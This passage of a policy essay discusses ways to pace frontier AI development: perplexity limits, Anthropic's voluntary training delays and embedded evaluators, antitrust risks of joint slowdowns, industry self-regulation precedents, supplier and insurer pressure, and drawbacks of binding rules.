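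Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, likes the idea of a shared measure but argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also argues that a limit on loss would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which it does not restrict. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much improvement such a limit might miss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of abilities still rose 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If leading closed models behave similarly, a limit on perplexity alone would slow progress by about half at most, and perhaps by less if developers moved their spending to the unrestricted stages of training.

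Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put more emphasis on verification. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. The Shenzhen factories' behavior on visiting days suggests that evaluators who are present every day are harder to fool than visitors. But a company that gives evaluators access voluntarily can also end it.

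In a second essay on November 30, Amodei proposed laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, the speed at which AI improves itself, and the overall pace of development. Anthropic would start by voluntarily waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on more capable models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic left the longer wait to a law that would also bind its competitors.

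Amodei also revealed that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The delay is longer than OpenAI's eleven-day pause in September and shows that a newly listed company can accept a delay for safety. But outsiders can't easily check how much of the delay was due to safety, and Anthropic kept selling its existing models.

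Investors did not seem to mind. According to Parekh, Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the essay. One morning's movement in a volatile share price is weak evidence, especially since the essay contained other news, but it is a counterexample to the prediction that investors will punish any delay.

Joint limits bind only the companies that accept them. The earlier replacement test suggests that if most leading developers joined, fewer rivals could supply what the members held back. But a new developer could decline to join, hire researchers from the members and train the model the members had postponed. Amodei proposed separate coordination with China, where companies have no reason to follow an American agreement unless their own government wants them to.

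### The antitrust risk

US antitrust law generally forbids agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a slowdown agreement could look like one. On September 21, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that a new lawsuit accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers. Amodei had published the first essay about nine days earlier. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk had responded favorably to it.

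A good motive may not be a defense in an antitrust case. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers could agree not to compete on price because competition would endanger public safety. AI companies therefore have reason to want protection from antitrust lawsuits. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. The administration's term in the headline, "moat-digging," implies that established companies wanted to keep competitors out. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

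Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption. Several instead wanted guidance from the authorities, such as a letter from the Justice Department on whether it would challenge a particular agreement. One pointed out that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

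Sharing test methods carries much less legal risk than agreeing not to release a model before a set date. Developers could also adopt the same limits separately, as Pachocki suggested, without promising each other anything. That would lower the legal risk, but each company could drop the limits whenever it liked.

### Responsible Care and other industry programs

The chemical industry tried a joint pledge after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In 1988 the main US trade association required its members to follow Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes. For years the association did not require independent checks or punish members that ignored the codes.

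*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) uses the Toxics Release Inventory to compare members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical companies. Companies that polluted more than others in their industry were more likely to join, and membership let them share the reputation of cleaner companies. Members did not improve faster than nonmembers, and may have improved more slowly.

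Later research was less favorable on pollution but more favorable on accidents. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that participation raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent relative to comparable plants. In a companion study, they estimated that participation cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69 percent. An explosion can destroy the company's own plant and injure its workers, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. If AI developers behave similarly, an industry program may do more to prevent the theft of model weights than the release of a model that mainly endangers the public.

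Outside checks seem to help. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, found that US plants certified under ISO 14001, an environmental management standard with independent audits, reduced their emissions faster than other plants. The chemical association later required independent certification too.

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear plant operators went further and founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades every plant. The industry's mutual insurer requires membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. A federal regulator can also shut a plant down. Members include investor-owned utilities and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority. Unlike a private company starting a reactor, however, a new AI developer doesn't need a license to train a model.

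### Customers, insurers and suppliers

Business customers can write safety requirements into contracts with any seller. Around 2000, Ford and General Motors required their suppliers to obtain ISO 14001 certification. A bank or hospital could similarly require an independent audit of an AI developer. This works best when customers care about the same danger as the public. A bank may insist that a model protect its data without asking whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

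Insurers could charge careless developers more, but they are wary of covering AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. No policy would cover the full cost of a catastrophe. Unless a law or a major customer requires coverage, a developer can also avoid this pressure by not buying insurance.

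Suppliers can be much more powerful if there are only a few of them. Pornhub's parent company was privately owned, so campaigners could not have used shareholder proposals to put pressure on its owners. But in December 2020, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub after reports of child sexual abuse videos on the site, and within days it removed millions of videos from unverified users.

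A supplier has less power over a customer that can switch to another supplier. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a privately held social network, because of violent posts. Parler was back online with a different host about five weeks later.

Frontier developers depend on a few cloud providers and chip suppliers, most notably Nvidia, so these companies could in theory require every large customer to follow a safety framework. But they profit from selling computing power, and some also own stakes in developers. Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. If one of them cut off a reckless developer it partly owned, it could lose both the revenue and some of the value of its stake.

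A developer can also become its own supplier. Google designs its own AI chips, and xAI built its own data centers. Z.ai said in January 2026 that it had trained an image model entirely on Chinese-made Huawei chips. Pressure through suppliers is therefore most likely to work on a newcomer, whoever owns it, that rents its computers from an American company. Relying on such pressure also risks giving a few suppliers the power to block their competitors.

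### The case against binding rules

Binding rules can keep out careful newcomers as well as careless ones. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the EU's data protection law led about a third of the apps in Google's store to leave and halved the arrival of new ones. The effect on AI would probably be smaller because a frontier developer has far more money than most app makers, but Google can still afford a large legal department more easily than a startup can.

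Revenue thresholds like California's spare startups most of this cost, but they also leave a gap that a reckless startup could exploit. Lawmakers could narrow that gap by exempting small developers from paperwork while still requiring them to test their most dangerous models.

Fixed technical limits also become outdated quickly. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, performance that takes 10^26 operations today would take half as many in eight months, which is below the American threshold, and 1.25 × 10^25 in two years. California's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but the legislature has to pass them. One of the Chamber's antitrust experts preferred agency guidance to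 a statute because agencies can change or withdraw guidance more easily.

Vague rules avoid this problem but may leave companies unsure what to do. New York Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the first version of the RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final act lets the state's financial regulator write more detailed rules and revise them without a new law.

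Companies may also threaten to move abroad. Moving its headquarters would not help a developer much if the law applies to any model sold in the country, but the developer could keep its products out of a strict market. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new model from the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. Europeans lost access to the model but still faced any of its risks that could cross borders. A rule in one large market therefore works best on developers that need customers there, and worst on those based elsewhere that give their models away.
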